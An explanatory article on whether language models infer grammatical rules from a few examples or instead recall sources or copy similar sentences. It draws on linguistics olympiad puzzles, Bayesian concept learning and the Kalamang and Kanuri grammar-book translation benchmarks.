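# Rule induction and source recall in language models: can they infer unstated rules from a few examples?

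## What it means to infer a rule rather than recall or interpolate

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Rule induction is the ability to work out an unstated rule from a few examples and apply it to new cases. Children do this when they learn to form plurals, and linguists do it when they describe a language for the first time. It is hard to establish whether language models do it, because a model trained on much of the internet may reach a correct answer in other ways.

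Many of the experiments on this question use puzzles from linguistics olympiads for secondary-school students. Contestants receive sentences in a foreign language with their translations, and must translate new ones. The organisers pick languages that contestants are unlikely to know. *From Rosetta to Match-Up* (Majmudar, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 235 puzzles the UK olympiad published between 2010 and 2025 cover 206 languages, 186 of which appear in only one puzzle. Researchers hope that the languages are also unfamiliar to the models they test.

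### A puzzle in Ayutla Mixe

Ayutla Mixe is an indigenous language of Oaxaca, in southern Mexico, with 3,617 speakers according to the Endangered Languages Project. The puzzle below comes from modeLing, a set of olympiad-style puzzles that Chi and colleagues published in 2024. *UNVEILING* (Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) reprints it with corrections. Five of the puzzle's sentence pairs are enough to show how it works.

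| Ayutla Mixe | English |
|---|---|
| Ëjts nexp | I see |
| Mejts mtunp | You work |
| Yë' maxu'unk yexp | The baby sees |
| Mejts Juan mtunpy | You work for Juan |
| Ëjts yë' maxu'unk nexyejtpy | I watch the baby |

Two more pairs give the words *yë'ë* ("he" or "him") and *yë' uk* ("the dog"). The solver must then translate "I work for him" and "The baby watches the dog".

The two verbs for seeing, *nexp* and *yexp*, differ only in their first letter, and their sentences differ only in who sees, so *n-* appears to go with "I" and *y-* with "the baby". *Mtunp* has *m-*, which then goes with "you". "You work" and "You work for Juan" have almost the same verb, except that *mtunp* becomes *mtunpy* when the sentence gains a second person. "I watch the baby" also has a verb in *-py*, so a verb seems to end in *-p* when it stands alone and in *-py* when it has an object. The object stands before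 the verb. These steps correctly translate "I work for him" as *Ëjts*, then *yë'ë*, then *n-* plus *tun* plus *-py*, which gives *Ëjts yë'ë ntunpy*. They also correctly translate "The baby watches the dog" as *Yë' maxu'unk yë' uk yexyejtpy*.

Morphemes are the smallest units of a word that carry meaning, such as *n-*, *tun* and *-py*. The word *ntunpy* does not occur in the examples, so the solver has to build it from morphemes that do.

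Choudhary and colleagues gave the puzzle to ten models released by 2024, and none solved more than one of its questions. They also tried inserting spaces between the morphemes of nine difficult puzzles. With that help, Llama 3 70B went from 40% to 100% on a puzzle in Kutenai, a language of North America, but it stayed at zero on the Mixe puzzle, so finding the morphemes was evidently not its only difficulty there. On the full set of 64 puzzles, the best of the earlier scores were between 47% and 53%. DeepSeek-R1, a later reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers), scored between 60% and 65%, depending on the wording of the prompt.

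### Three ways to the same answer

If a model produces *Ëjts yë'ë ntunpy*, it may have worked out the rules, or it may already have been trained on text in the language. Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Fine-tuning then changes the model's weights further by training it on a smaller, chosen set of data. In-context learning doesn't change the weights. The user puts examples in the prompt, and the model does the new task from them. A translation puzzle tests in-context learning, but the model can still use what it learned in pretraining and fine-tuning.

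*A Reference Grammar of Ayutla Mixe (Tukyo'm Ayuujk)* (Romero-Méndez, 2009), a freely downloadable doctoral dissertation, describes the language in more than 600 pages that a model could have seen in training. A reader of it would know that *tun* means "work" and that *n-* marks a first person who acts on someone else. They would also know that verbs without an object end in *-p*, while those with one take the suffix *-yp*, which often surfaces as *-py*. They could therefore write *ntunpy* without looking at the five examples. Source recall is answering in this way, from text about the same language or problem that the model saw in training. A model may have seen a language even if little has been written about it, and a single thorough grammar may be enough to invalidate a test of rule induction.

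A model can also recall the puzzle itself, and the Mixe puzzle is an unusually clear example. The original answer key gave *Ëjts yë'ë nexpy* as the translation of "I work for him". Choudhary and colleagues correct this, pointing out that *ex* is the root for "see", so the sentence cannot be about working. A model that had memorised the key would tend to give the wrong verb, while one that had worked out the rules would give the right verb and be marked wrong under the original key.

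Another shortcut, which needs no knowledge of the language, is to find the most similar example and swap words in it. This works for "The baby watches the dog" because one of the remaining pairs in the puzzle means "Juan watches him". Its verb already has a third-person subject and an object, so the solver can keep the verb whole and replace the two nouns. The answer is correct even though the solver has learned nothing about prefixes or endings. The shortcut fails on "I work for him". The nearest example is "You work for Juan", and swapping its words gives *Ëjts yë'ë mtunpy*, which still has the prefix for "you". This shortcut is interpolation in a loose sense, because the solver treats a new case like the stored cases it resembles, without a general rule.

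Only the third source, an inferred rule, lets a model answer both questions without outside knowledge. A model that has inferred a rule should also apply it consistently. Choudhary and colleagues found that the weaker models' correct answers were mostly chance matches and did not carry over to other questions in the same puzzle. Better models tended to apply a rule of word formation either throughout or not at all.

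How much of this a test can detect depends on the scoring. Exact match credits only answers identical to the reference, so *Ëjts yë'ë mtunpy* earns nothing. Translation researchers more often use chrF, which measures how many short character sequences the answer shares with the reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. A variant, chrF++, also counts shared words and word pairs. By the usual calculation, which uses sequences of one to six characters and ignores spaces, the copied answer earns a chrF of about 67, even though its one wrong letter is the one that marks the grammar. A high chrF score is therefore poor evidence that the solver inferred the rule, though it is good evidence of a usable translation. Exact match, however, gives no credit to a solver who understood the verb but misspelled "him". Majmudar and colleagues are stricter still and evaluate each puzzle as a whole, arguing that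 solvers need all of its examples together to find the patterns.

Experimenters can try to exclude recall by asking the questions without the examples (a no-context baseline) or by changing the language's spelling to disguise it (obfuscation). It is harder to exclude answers based on similarity to the examples, because the model needs those same examples to infer the rule.

### Why examples never settle a rule

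A solver who infers a rule from the examples, rather than recalling it, may still infer the wrong one. Suppose a solver of the Mixe puzzle also had to translate "I work", which is not one of its questions. The five pairs suggest *Ëjts ntunp*, with *n-* for "I" as in *nexp*. But according to Romero-Méndez, an ordinary main-clause verb without an object takes no prefix when the subject is in the first or third person. *Tuntëp*, which means "we work" or "they work", consists of the root, a plural marker and the ending *-p*, with no prefix. The rule "*n-* means I" therefore fits every example in the table but gives the wrong form here, and a solver who remembered the grammar would do better on this question than one who reasoned flawlessly from the data.

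More examples would expose that particular mistake, but any finite set of examples fits indefinitely many rules that give different answers for the next case. Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence. A learner that generalizes beyond its examples must therefore favor some of the rules that fit over others before it sees the data.

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, shows how such preferences combine with evidence:

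P(h|D) ∝ P(D|h) × P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis, such as a candidate rule, and D is the data. The prior P(h) is how probable the learner considers the rule before seeing any data. The likelihood P(D|h) is how probable the data would be if the rule were true. Their product, rescaled so that the results for all hypotheses add up to one, is the posterior P(h|D), the probability of the rule given the data.

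*Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, by the psychologist Tenenbaum, gives a concrete example. Someone has a set of numbers between 1 and 100 in mind and reveals four members, drawn at random: 16, 8, 2 and 64. These fit two hypotheses, "even numbers", a set of 50, and "powers of two", a set of six if 1 is left out. Suppose the learner starts with a prior of 0.9 for even numbers and 0.1 for powers of two.

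After the single example 16, the likelihoods are 1/50 for even numbers and 1/6 for powers of two. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.018 and about 0.0167, so powers of two has a posterior probability of 48%. After all four examples, the likelihoods are (1/50)⁴, or 1 in 6,250,000, and (1/6)⁴, or 1 in 1,296. Powers of two now has a posterior of 99.8%, because four random even numbers would be very unlikely to all be powers of two. Among rules that fit the examples, the one that covers fewer cases has the higher likelihood, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

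The prior matters too, as a third hypothesis shows. "Powers of two except 4 and 32" contains exactly the four numbers already seen, so its likelihood is (1/4)⁴, or 1 in 256, about five times that of "powers of two". No hypothesis can fit the data better than a list of the data, so a learner that used likelihood alone would memorise its examples and never generalise. A low prior rules out the odd hypothesis. If the learner considers it a thousand times less plausible than "powers of two", a fivefold advantage in fit is too small to make up for it.

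The calculation also relies on the examples being a random sample. Tenenbaum considers a learner that only checks whether a rule is consistent with the examples, and so gives every consistent rule a likelihood of one. For that learner, the odds between even numbers and powers of two stay at nine to one after four examples, or after any number of powers of two. The sentences in Olympiad puzzles are not a random sample. Puzzle writers select them so that the intended rule can be found, and experienced contestants exploit this by looking for the rule a writer would have had in mind.

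Two of the puzzles that Choudhary and colleagues gave to models, one in Mapudungun and one in Mixtepec Zapotec, have the same design and depend on the order of noun and adjective. Most models completely solved the Mapudungun puzzle, where the order is the same as in English, but none solved more than 30% of the questions in the Zapotec puzzle, where the order is reversed. A prior favoring English-like grammar would explain the difference, but so would word-for-word substitution, which gives the right order in Mapudungun and the wrong order in Zapotec. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

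### What interpolation means

Critics often describe language models as interpolating between their training texts, which does not fit the strict meaning of the word well. In geometry, a new point is an interpolation if it lies inside the convex hull of the known points. The hull is the set of all weighted averages of those points, where the weights are nonnegative and add up to one. For points on a sheet of paper, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. According to *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020), a trained model's prediction for a point probably requires interpolation if the point is inside the hull of the training data, and requires extrapolation if it is outside.

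*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that by this definition modern models hardly ever interpolate, because their data have so many dimensions, or separate measurements describing each item. A new point is outside the hull if it lies further out than every training point in at least one direction, and with hundreds of dimensions there are a great many directions in which this can happen. The paper cites a theorem by Bárány and Füredi for points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull tends to zero if there are fewer than 2^(d/2)/d training points, and to one if there are more. The theorem concerns the limit of large d, but the threshold gives a rough idea of how many points are needed. It is about 51 for 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100.

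Real data behave similarly. The paper used CIFAR, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images, and converted each image into the 512 numbers a trained network uses to represent it. With 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 92% of the test images lay inside the hull of the training images. With 20 the share fell to 21%, and with 30 it was zero. Since such networks classify new images well, the paper concludes that whether images lie inside or outside the hull does not indicate how well a model generalises.

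There is a reply to this. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, compressed the activity of a network's last hidden layer and found that it really varies along only a few dimensions, fewer in better models. In that reduced space most test items do lie inside the hull. But Bonnasse-Gahot too finds that membership of the hull does not seem to be the relevant criterion, so the two sides disagree about where the points lie and agree that it matters little. (Machine-learning researchers also speak of an "interpolation regime" when a model fits its training data without error, which is a separate matter.)

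The debate about rules in language models therefore requires the looser meaning of interpolation, in which a model answers a new case by its resemblance to stored ones. This is closer to what the critics mean, but it depends on what counts as resemblance. The stored form closest in spelling to *ntunpy* is *mtunpy*, and copying it gives the wrong answer. If the measure of similarity weighted the person of the subject and the presence of an object separately, the model could get the right form from the stored cases, but it would be hard to say how this procedure differed from following a rule.

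Tenenbaum's experiment suggests that rules and similarity are two ends of a continuum. Eight people rated how likely various numbers were to belong to a hidden set. Given only 16, they rated most numbers about equally, with slightly higher ratings for numbers similar to 16. Given 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected nearly everything else. Given 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted numbers close to those four, and their ratings fell off with distance. A single Bayesian model, which weighted every hypothesis by its posterior probability, reproduced all three patterns and accounted for 91% of the variation in the ratings. A model that used only similarity accounted for 74%, and one that always picked the most specific rule accounted for 47%. In the Bayesian model, behaviour looks like rule-following when one hypothesis has most of the probability, and more like similarity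 as the probability is spread over many overlapping hypotheses. The distinction is still useful in experiments if the test includes cases where a rule and surface resemblance give different answers.

### The stochastic parrot and the reply

A puzzle solver infers both how forms are arranged and what they mean, for example that *tun* has to do with working and that *-py* signals an object. "Semantic induction" is a convenient, though not standard, name for inferring how forms map to meanings. The best-known objection to language models applies to this part of the task.

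*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argues that language pairs forms with meanings, and that a language model's training data contain only the forms. It describes a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms it has observed", guided by the probabilities with which they combine and "without any reference to meaning". The paper calls such a model a "stochastic parrot" because it repeats what it has observed, with an element of chance. It argues that the output seems coherent because readers habitually look for a speaker's intention behind words. It also cites tests of language understanding on which models did well until researchers removed accidental clues from the questions. The paper discusses models of its time, such as BERT and GPT-3.

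Others have since drawn a stronger conclusion from the phrase. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) describes this conclusion in order to reject it. It holds that a model may do more than repeat its training text word for word, but cannot get beyond statistical pattern matching to abstraction or reasoning. Everything the model produces would then follow from which words tend to occur together and from similar surface regularities. In the Mixe puzzle, this would mean that a model could recall *ntunpy* or copy something like it but could not derive it.

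Zimmerman and colleagues reply that statistical learning and abstraction are compatible. Training makes a model better at predicting text, and an abstract rule may be the most compact way to do that. For example, a language with 1,000 verb roots, three person prefixes and two endings, all freely combined, would have 6,000 verb forms. A model could store every form, or it could store the 1,005 parts and a rule for joining them, which would also predict forms that never appeared in the training text. On this view, abstractions arise because they compress the data. The researchers support this argument with tests in which models follow invented language rules that contradict familiar patterns. They describe the results as proof that some abstraction exists, but do not claim that models understand as people do.

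A model won't necessarily learn a rule just because it is more compact than a list. A model with billions of weights can easily store 6,000 verb forms, and for common verbs a stored list predicts just as well as the rule. The rule helps mainly with rare and new combinations, so whether a model learns it may well depend on the data, the model's size and the training method.

The two sides are also partly arguing about different things. In a translation puzzle, the model maps Mixe forms to English forms. If English is only form to the model, as Bender and colleagues maintain, a perfect score would not refute their point about meaning. It could refute the strong reading, but only if the model could not rely on recall or copying. Zimmerman and colleagues themselves stress that a plausible output does not reveal the process that produced it.

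## Learning Kalamang from one grammar book

A published grammar can spoil a test of rule induction if a model has already trained on it. In 2023, Tanzer and colleagues instead put the grammar in the prompt. They gave several models a book describing Kalamang, a language the models were unlikely to know, along with a word list and some translated sentences. Their paper, *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, calls this test Machine Translation from One Book. Researchers were still using the test in 2026, for example in *SIEVE*, which tries to teach a model such material by changing its weights.

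Kalamang is a Papuan language of the Karas Islands, off the coast of West Papua in Indonesia. Eline Visser, a linguist and co-author of the benchmark, published a grammar of it in 2022 that puts the number of speakers at around 130. NLP News' *True Zero-shot MT* gives the reasons for choosing Kalamang. Kalamang text is essentially absent from models' training data, and the language has no close relative with many speakers. It uses the Latin alphabet, which models process easily, and the community gave permission to use its data.

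*Cartridges* (2025) describes the materials as Visser's grammar in plain text, a bilingual word list and 375 pairs of sentences. Most models in 2023 could not process a whole book at once, so Tanzer and colleagues also prepared extracts. The shorter one, about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), combines an overview chapter with a table of morphemes and the word list. The longer one, about 100,000 tokens, contains the chapters they considered most important for translation.

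This is not a pure test of rule induction, because the book states many of the rules and a model can also succeed by looking them up and following them.

### A human learner and Gemini 1.5

The best models of 2023 scored 44.7 chrF translating from Kalamang into English and 45.8 from English into Kalamang. Tanzer, a human who had studied the same materials, scored 51.6 and 57.0. According to NLP News, Tanzer read the grammar for more than ten hours and then translated the test sentences over several weeks, with the sentence pairs and the internet for reference.

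In February 2024 Google presented Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could take in the entire book. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 59.1 chrF when translating into Kalamang, slightly above the human learner. The model was still behind the learner when translating from Kalamang into English, with a rating of 4.36 out of 6 against 5.52, according to Computer Weekly's *Google claims AI advances with Gemini LLM*.

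Slator's *Google AI Chief Touts Ultra Low Resource Machine Translation* quotes a sceptic who asked whether any of the roughly 200 people able to judge the translations had done so; none had. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* that Google had the human learner, who was not fluent, rate both the model's translations and the learner's own. They also object that the learner could keep learning from the test sentences, whereas a model starts afresh with each one. Google compared the model with one diligent beginner, and a fluent speaker might rank the translations differently.

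### Splitting the book in two

To find out which part of the book had helped, Aycock and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of the input to see how much it contributed. They separated Visser's example sentences and word pairs from the prose that explains the grammar, and prompted a model with one part at a time. They used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Pro, and scored its translations with chrF++, so their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The table gives the main results, with a few other prompts for comparison.

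| Material in the prompt | Into Kalamang | Into English | Approximate length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0 | 12.7 | 0 |
| Whole grammar book | 34.4 | 34.4 | 99,600 |
| The book's examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 | 18,300 |
| The book's explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 | 81,300 |
| Word list only | 29.1 | 27.9 | 9,000 |
| Sentences from the book, no glosses | 26.6 | 33.1 | 15,600 |
| The same sentences with glosses | 33.7 | 32.8 | 22,700 |
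| A few sentences similar to the one being translated | 38.9 | 33.4 | 850 |

The book's examples alone worked as well as the whole book for translating into English, although they make up less than a fifth of it, but the whole book scored 3.6 points higher for translating into Kalamang. The explanations alone did much worse than the examples in both directions, and worse than a plain word list one-ninth their length.

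The explanations nevertheless doubled the score that the model got with no material. The model may have done this without following any rule, because grammatical explanations also mention words. For example, Visser writes that *lenget* "villager" comes from *leng* "village", and a model can pick up both words as if from a dictionary. The appendices to the preprint *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) report what share of the different words in the correct Kalamang translations also occur in each prompt: 35% for the explanations, 41.4% for the examples and 45.7% for the whole book.

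Aycock and colleagues argue that this coverage accounts for the book's 3.6-point lead. Across all their prompts for translation into Kalamang, they fitted the line

chrF++ = 0.37 × coverage + 14.38

where coverage is the percentage of test words in the prompt. The line explains 84% of the variation in scores. It predicts, however, that the book's additional 4.3 percentage points of coverage should be worth only about 1.6 points of chrF++. The other two points could come from the explanations, or from chance, since the test has only 100 sentences.

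Coverage doesn't fully explain the scores either. The last row of the table shows the result of retrieving up to five sentences for each word of the input, choosing those with the longest matching strings of letters. Over the whole test, these sentences covered exactly as many of the test words as the full set of sentences without glosses, but the score into Kalamang rose from 26.6 to 38.9, which is also better than the score with the whole book. Retrieval would help a model that translates by finding a similar sentence and adapting it. It would also help a model that infers rules, because the retrieved sentences are more likely to show the relevant ones and there is less irrelevant text to search.

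### What a gloss adds

The "examples" half of the book is not free of grammatical analysis, because Visser's sentences come with interlinear glosses. A gloss is a line between the original and its translation that labels each morpheme, as in this example from the grammar:

| bal | se | sor=at | koraru |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | IAM | fish=OBJ | bite |

The sentence, *Bal se sorat koraru* in ordinary spelling, means "The dog has bitten the fish". The equals sign separates *sor*, "fish", from *-at*, which marks the object (OBJ). IAM labels *se*, which means roughly "already". The gloss shows in one line that the verb comes last and that the ending on "fish" marks the object. A reader with only the sentence and its translation would have to infer both.

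The glosses helped a good deal with translation into Kalamang. They raised Gemini's score from 26.6 to 33.7, even though the glossed version covered fewer of the test words than the plain one, and raised the score of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, from 7.3 to 20.3. They made little difference to translation into English. This makes sense, since a model writing Kalamang has to produce the markers itself, while a model translating into English can often ignore them and still get the gist.

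Aycock and colleagues found no evidence that models make effective use of grammatical explanations for translation. A linguist's analysis did help when it was attached to the words of an example as glosses, but prose about the same language did not help measurably. When a model translates well from glossed sentences, the linguist has already done part of the rule induction.

The ablation is also a somewhat unfair test of the explanations. A reader who understood every rule of Kalamang but knew only a third of the words would still translate badly. The low score for explanations therefore mixes two failures, not knowing the words and not applying the rules.

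### A small model that cannot read the book

As a further check, Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned NLLB, a translation model from Meta with 1.3 billion weights, on the book's sentence pairs, which took an hour on a single graphics processor. NLLB cannot follow a grammar's instructions, but it scored 34.2 when translating into Kalamang, almost the same as Gemini with the whole book. It scored 28.6 into English, about six points behind Gemini. Adding another 400 sentence pairs raised its scores to 38.7 into Kalamang and 36.9 into English.

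A model can evidently reach a score in the mid-thirties without reading any description of the language, which undermines the idea that Gemini's score came from studying the grammar. NLLB may still have learned rules, since a network may well pick up a regular object marker while training on 1,200 sentences.

The researchers also repeated the ablation on Nepali and Guarani, which models partly know from training. Gemini scored 26.6 when translating into Guarani with no material. The whole grammar lowered this to 22.2 and the explanations alone to 19.3, while the examples left it almost unchanged at 25.8. Nepali scores hardly changed. A long prompt may do more harm than good when a model can draw on its training.

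### Testing the grammar directly

Translation may have been the wrong task, so Aycock and colleagues tried two others that depend more on grammar. In one, Gemini saw a real Kalamang sentence next to a scrambled version and had to pick the original. When all the words were shuffled, it was right 54% of the time with no material, which is close to guessing. It was right 62% of the time with the explanations, 76% with the whole book and 80% with the examples. When only two neighbouring words were swapped, it scored between 62% and 65% with every kind of material. In English, it was almost always right.

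Telling a sentence from a complete jumble requires little grammar, so the harder version is more informative. The book helped only slightly in that version. This result may understate the model's ability, because none of the researchers speaks Kalamang and some of the altered sentences may be grammatical.

In the other task, the model wrote glosses for 97 sentences. It labelled 45.4% of morphemes correctly when given the examples, 40.1% with the whole book and 21% with the explanations. The best of several systems trained specifically for glossing reached 45.2%.

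The researchers also replaced Visser's prose with a "typological prompt". In the Grambank database, linguists have recorded the features of many languages as answers to a fixed list of questions. One question is whether a language has definite or specific articles, and the answer is no for Kalamang and yes for English. The prompt lists such answers for both languages, with an explanation of each feature. Combined with the examples, this prompt gave the best results on both grammar tasks, 83% on shuffled sentences and 46.1% of morphemes.

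Aycock and colleagues take this as a sign that models can use grammatical knowledge when it is given in a suitable form. But the gains over the examples alone are at most three points on the sentence task and 0.7 on the glosses. With about 100 sentences in each test, differences this small could easily be due to chance. For translation, adding the typological prompt to the examples gave a score of 31.4 into Kalamang, lower than with the whole book, and 35.2 into English, slightly higher than with the book.

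### Which rules did the model infer?

If models learn Kalamang mainly from examples, they may be inferring rules that the examples don't state. But they may also be only copying similar sentences, as in the Mixe puzzle, or inferring the wrong rules.

The object marker *-at* illustrates the problem. According to Visser's grammar, it attaches to the last word of the object phrase. In *Ma sontum lengetat merengguen*, "He gathered the village people", the object is *sontum lenget*, and only *lenget* takes the ending. The marker also appears on *sor* in the sentence about the dog, and on *an*, "me", in another of the book's examples. Those two examples fit the grammar's rule, but they also fit a rule that *-at* attaches to the noun or pronoun that names the object. A sentence whose object ends in another kind of word would show which rule a model had adopted. None of the scores above is reported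 separately for such sentences.

As with the Mixe verb, chrF barely penalizes such mistakes. *Bal se sor koraru*, which lacks the object marker, would score about 66 against the correct *Bal se sorat koraru*. That is higher than Gemini 1.5's average score, which beat the human learner's.

Low scores without the book do not fully rule out recall. Aycock and colleagues note that the test sentences have been online since November 2020, in a Kalamang dictionary and its public code repository. They argue that this does not matter, because the model translates so badly when given no material. For example, it rendered *Ma kaleuna ning*, "He has a kidney-disease", as "You are very kind". Such poor translations are good evidence that the model could not simply recite the answers, but weaker evidence against partial memories that become useful only once the prompt supplies related words.

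Gemini clearly used knowledge from outside the prompt in translating one of the sample sentences. The sentence mentions a man named Camat, and Gemini translated his name as "District Officer", the meaning of *camat* in Indonesian. It did this both with the whole book and with the explanations alone. It seems to have turned to Indonesian when it could not find a word.

The test set is small and easy, which limits what anyone can conclude from it. Tanzer and colleagues had 50 short sentences for each direction, which Aycock and colleagues pooled into 100. Standard translation tests have between 500 and 2,000. To find out how easy the sentences were, the researchers had Google Translate put them into Dutch, German, French and Spanish, and Gemini's scores in these languages were far above its best Kalamang results. They also cite research suggesting that systems must differ by about three chrF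 points before more than 90% of people agree on which is better. The gap of seven or eight points between examples and explanations is clearly larger than that, but the gap between the examples and the whole book is barely larger, if at all.

Liu, Neubig and Andreas looked more directly at whether a model's answers agree with the rules it can state, partly with Kalamang.

### A second language and a second human learner

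Kanuri has about 9.7 million speakers around Lake Chad, but little of it is online. Shaw and colleagues scanned a 373-page grammar from 1981 that no one had digitised, so that models could not have trained on it. They then wrote 2,000 English sentences and had native speakers translate them. Half of the sentences used words from a Kanuri dictionary, and the rest used terms from a glossary for aid workers, such as "biodata" and "unsanitary".

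The researchers expected the grammar to be most useful for the humanitarian sentences, which are unlike any of its examples. They gave GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, the dictionary and either the full grammar or just the 2,001 example sentences taken from it.

| Material for GPT-4.1 or the linguist | Dictionary sentences (chrF) | Humanitarian sentences (chrF) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.6 | 16.0 |
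| Full grammar, including its examples | 17.7 | 23.4 |
| Examples only | 19.2 | 24.3 |
| A linguist with the full grammar | 19.3 | not tested |

The explanations did not help with either kind of sentence, and the scores were slightly better without them. Human judgements also tended to favour leaving them out, but most of the differences were within one standard deviation. Native speakers compared translations for fluency, and an English speaker compared them for accuracy after other speakers had translated them back. A score of 100% would mean that judges could not tell a translation from a native speaker's. The dictionary sentences scored 15% for fluency with the examples alone and 9% with the full grammar. For accuracy, they scored 29% and 21%. The humanitarian sentences scored 35% for accuracy with either.

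The linguist in the table, a native English speaker with no significant knowledge of Kanuri, analysed each of 102 sentences, looked up the words and then consulted the relevant chapters. The linguist scored 19.3, about the same as the model. Shaw and colleagues infer that a grammar is a poor substitute for a collection of sentences when the task is translation. Their result also makes the Kalamang ablation harder to interpret. A trained linguist presumably understood the explanations and still scored low, so a model's low score with a grammar book does not by itself show that it failed to understand the book.

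Shaw and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 on Kalamang. It scored 17.4 chrF with no material, 44.7 with only the grammar, 56.7 with only parallel sentences and 58.2 with both, though the paper's text gives the overall result as 56.6. With standard deviations of about three points, the difference between using parallel sentences alone and adding the grammar is negligible. The same model scored at most 32.6 on simple sentences from a Kanuri phrasebook, which is further evidence that the Kalamang test is easy. They also mention a study of 16 languages by Hus and Anastasopoulos, in which GPT-4 Turbo did better with a dictionary and sentences than with the full grammar in all but three cases.

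### Giving the model the right rule

Unlike these experiments, *Read it in Two Steps* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) isolates the step of applying a rule. It uses Zhuang, a language of southern China that current models hardly understood. The researchers collected 109 grammar rules from two textbooks and matched each rule with phrases or sentences that need it, 608 in all. The prompt always includes the meanings of the words, so mistakes cannot come from not knowing the vocabulary.

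One of the rules says that adjectives follow nouns, so that "yellow hair" is *byoem henj*, literally "hair yellow". Word-for-word substitution from Chinese gives the wrong order, as it did from English in the Zapotec puzzle. These are the chrF++ scores for Qwen-2.5-72B, an open Chinese model, translating from Chinese into Zhuang:

| Material in addition to the word meanings | chrF++ |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1 |
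| A random rule | 49.3 |
| The right rule | 78.7 |
| Two examples of the right rule | 80.1 |
| The right rule and two examples | 91.0 |

The random rule, used as a control, made no difference, so the improvement of nearly 30 points with the right rule came from the rule's content. This is much better evidence that a model can follow a grammatical description than anything in the Kalamang ablation. A stated rule helped about as much as two examples, and combining them helped more than either alone. Models have also shown some capacity to learn from stated rules in experiments with constructed languages.

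The main difficulty was finding the right rule. When Zhang and colleagues put all 109 rules in the prompt and asked which ones a sentence required, Qwen found about half of the required rules. When they asked about each rule separately, it found more than 80%. Translation quality fell sharply as they added irrelevant rules to the right one. A 500-page grammar contains far more irrelevant material, which may be much of the reason Visser's explanations helped so little.

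Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite each rule as a short comment and a Python-style function, with conditions for exceptions and reordering steps for changes in word order. When Qwen was given the right rule in this form, its score for translating into Zhuang rose from 78.7 to 86.7. For translating into Chinese, the gain was largest on the hard rules, which involve more steps, where the score rose from 34.6 to 48.6. The right rules were also slightly easier to find as code. The score for translating into Chinese was 42.6 with all the textual rules in the prompt, and 55.7 when the coded rules were checked one at a time and those selected were then applied.

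They also tried this with Kalamang, using sentences from Visser's grammar and the paragraphs that explain them. Here the rules helped much less. Translating into Kalamang, Qwen scored 8.6 without word meanings or rules, 63.8 with word meanings, and 67.3 with word meanings and the relevant rule. Replacing the relevant rule with a random one gave 63.5. Most sentences in the book depend on several rules at once, so the one paragraph supplied was seldom enough. The large gain from word meanings also confirms that much of a Kalamang score depends on vocabulary.

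These results concern how well models apply rules that someone else has formulated. A model could do this well and still be unable to infer from a few phrases that adjectives follow nouns. The two Zhuang examples come closer to testing induction because they illustrate the rule without stating it, but they also give the model a pattern to copy. Models are also limited in how well they apply stated rules. *Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (2026), which gave models a formal grammar and no examples, found weaknesses with larger grammars and unfamiliar scripts.

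### Training a model to use the materials

In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can learn the general skill of translating from such materials. They trained two small models, with three and four billion weights, on four varieties of Romansh, a language spoken in Switzerland, and on seven other languages, but not on Kalamang. Each prompt contained dictionary entries for the words in the sentence, three or five similar sentence pairs and, where available, two passages from a grammar. The models had to reason step by step before translating.

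They compared two methods of training. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the reference translation. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several translations of its own, and a program rewards each according to its chrF score. The advantage of translation *i* is

A_i = (r_i − μ) / σ

where r_i is its reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. If four attempts earn 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training then makes the last one more likely and the first one less likely. The reward does not depend on how the model reasoned.

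On the Romansh varieties used in training, the four-billion-weight model scored 60 chrF after supervised fine-tuning and 52 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning did better on languages outside the training set. Translating into Kalamang, the model scored 25.6 before either kind of training, 28.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 34.6 after reinforcement learning. Averaged over Kalamang and four other unfamiliar languages, the scores were 18, 9 and 27, so supervised fine-tuning had made the model worse. Without the materials in its prompt, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored only 17 into Kalamang, so its advantage came from using the prompt and not from knowledge of Kalamang stored in its weights.

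To see which materials mattered, Šnajdr and colleagues trained and tested further models with one of them missing.

| Materials in training and test | Into Kalamang (chrF) | Into English (chrF) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 34.6 | 38.4 |
| No grammar passages | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| No sentence pairs | 27.3 | 29.3 |
| No dictionary | 26.3 | 31.5 |
| None | 17.0 | 19.7 |

Even a model trained to use its materials gained almost nothing from the grammar passages. But the researchers had selected these passages by matching strings of letters, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that passages chosen this way will often contain the wrong rule.

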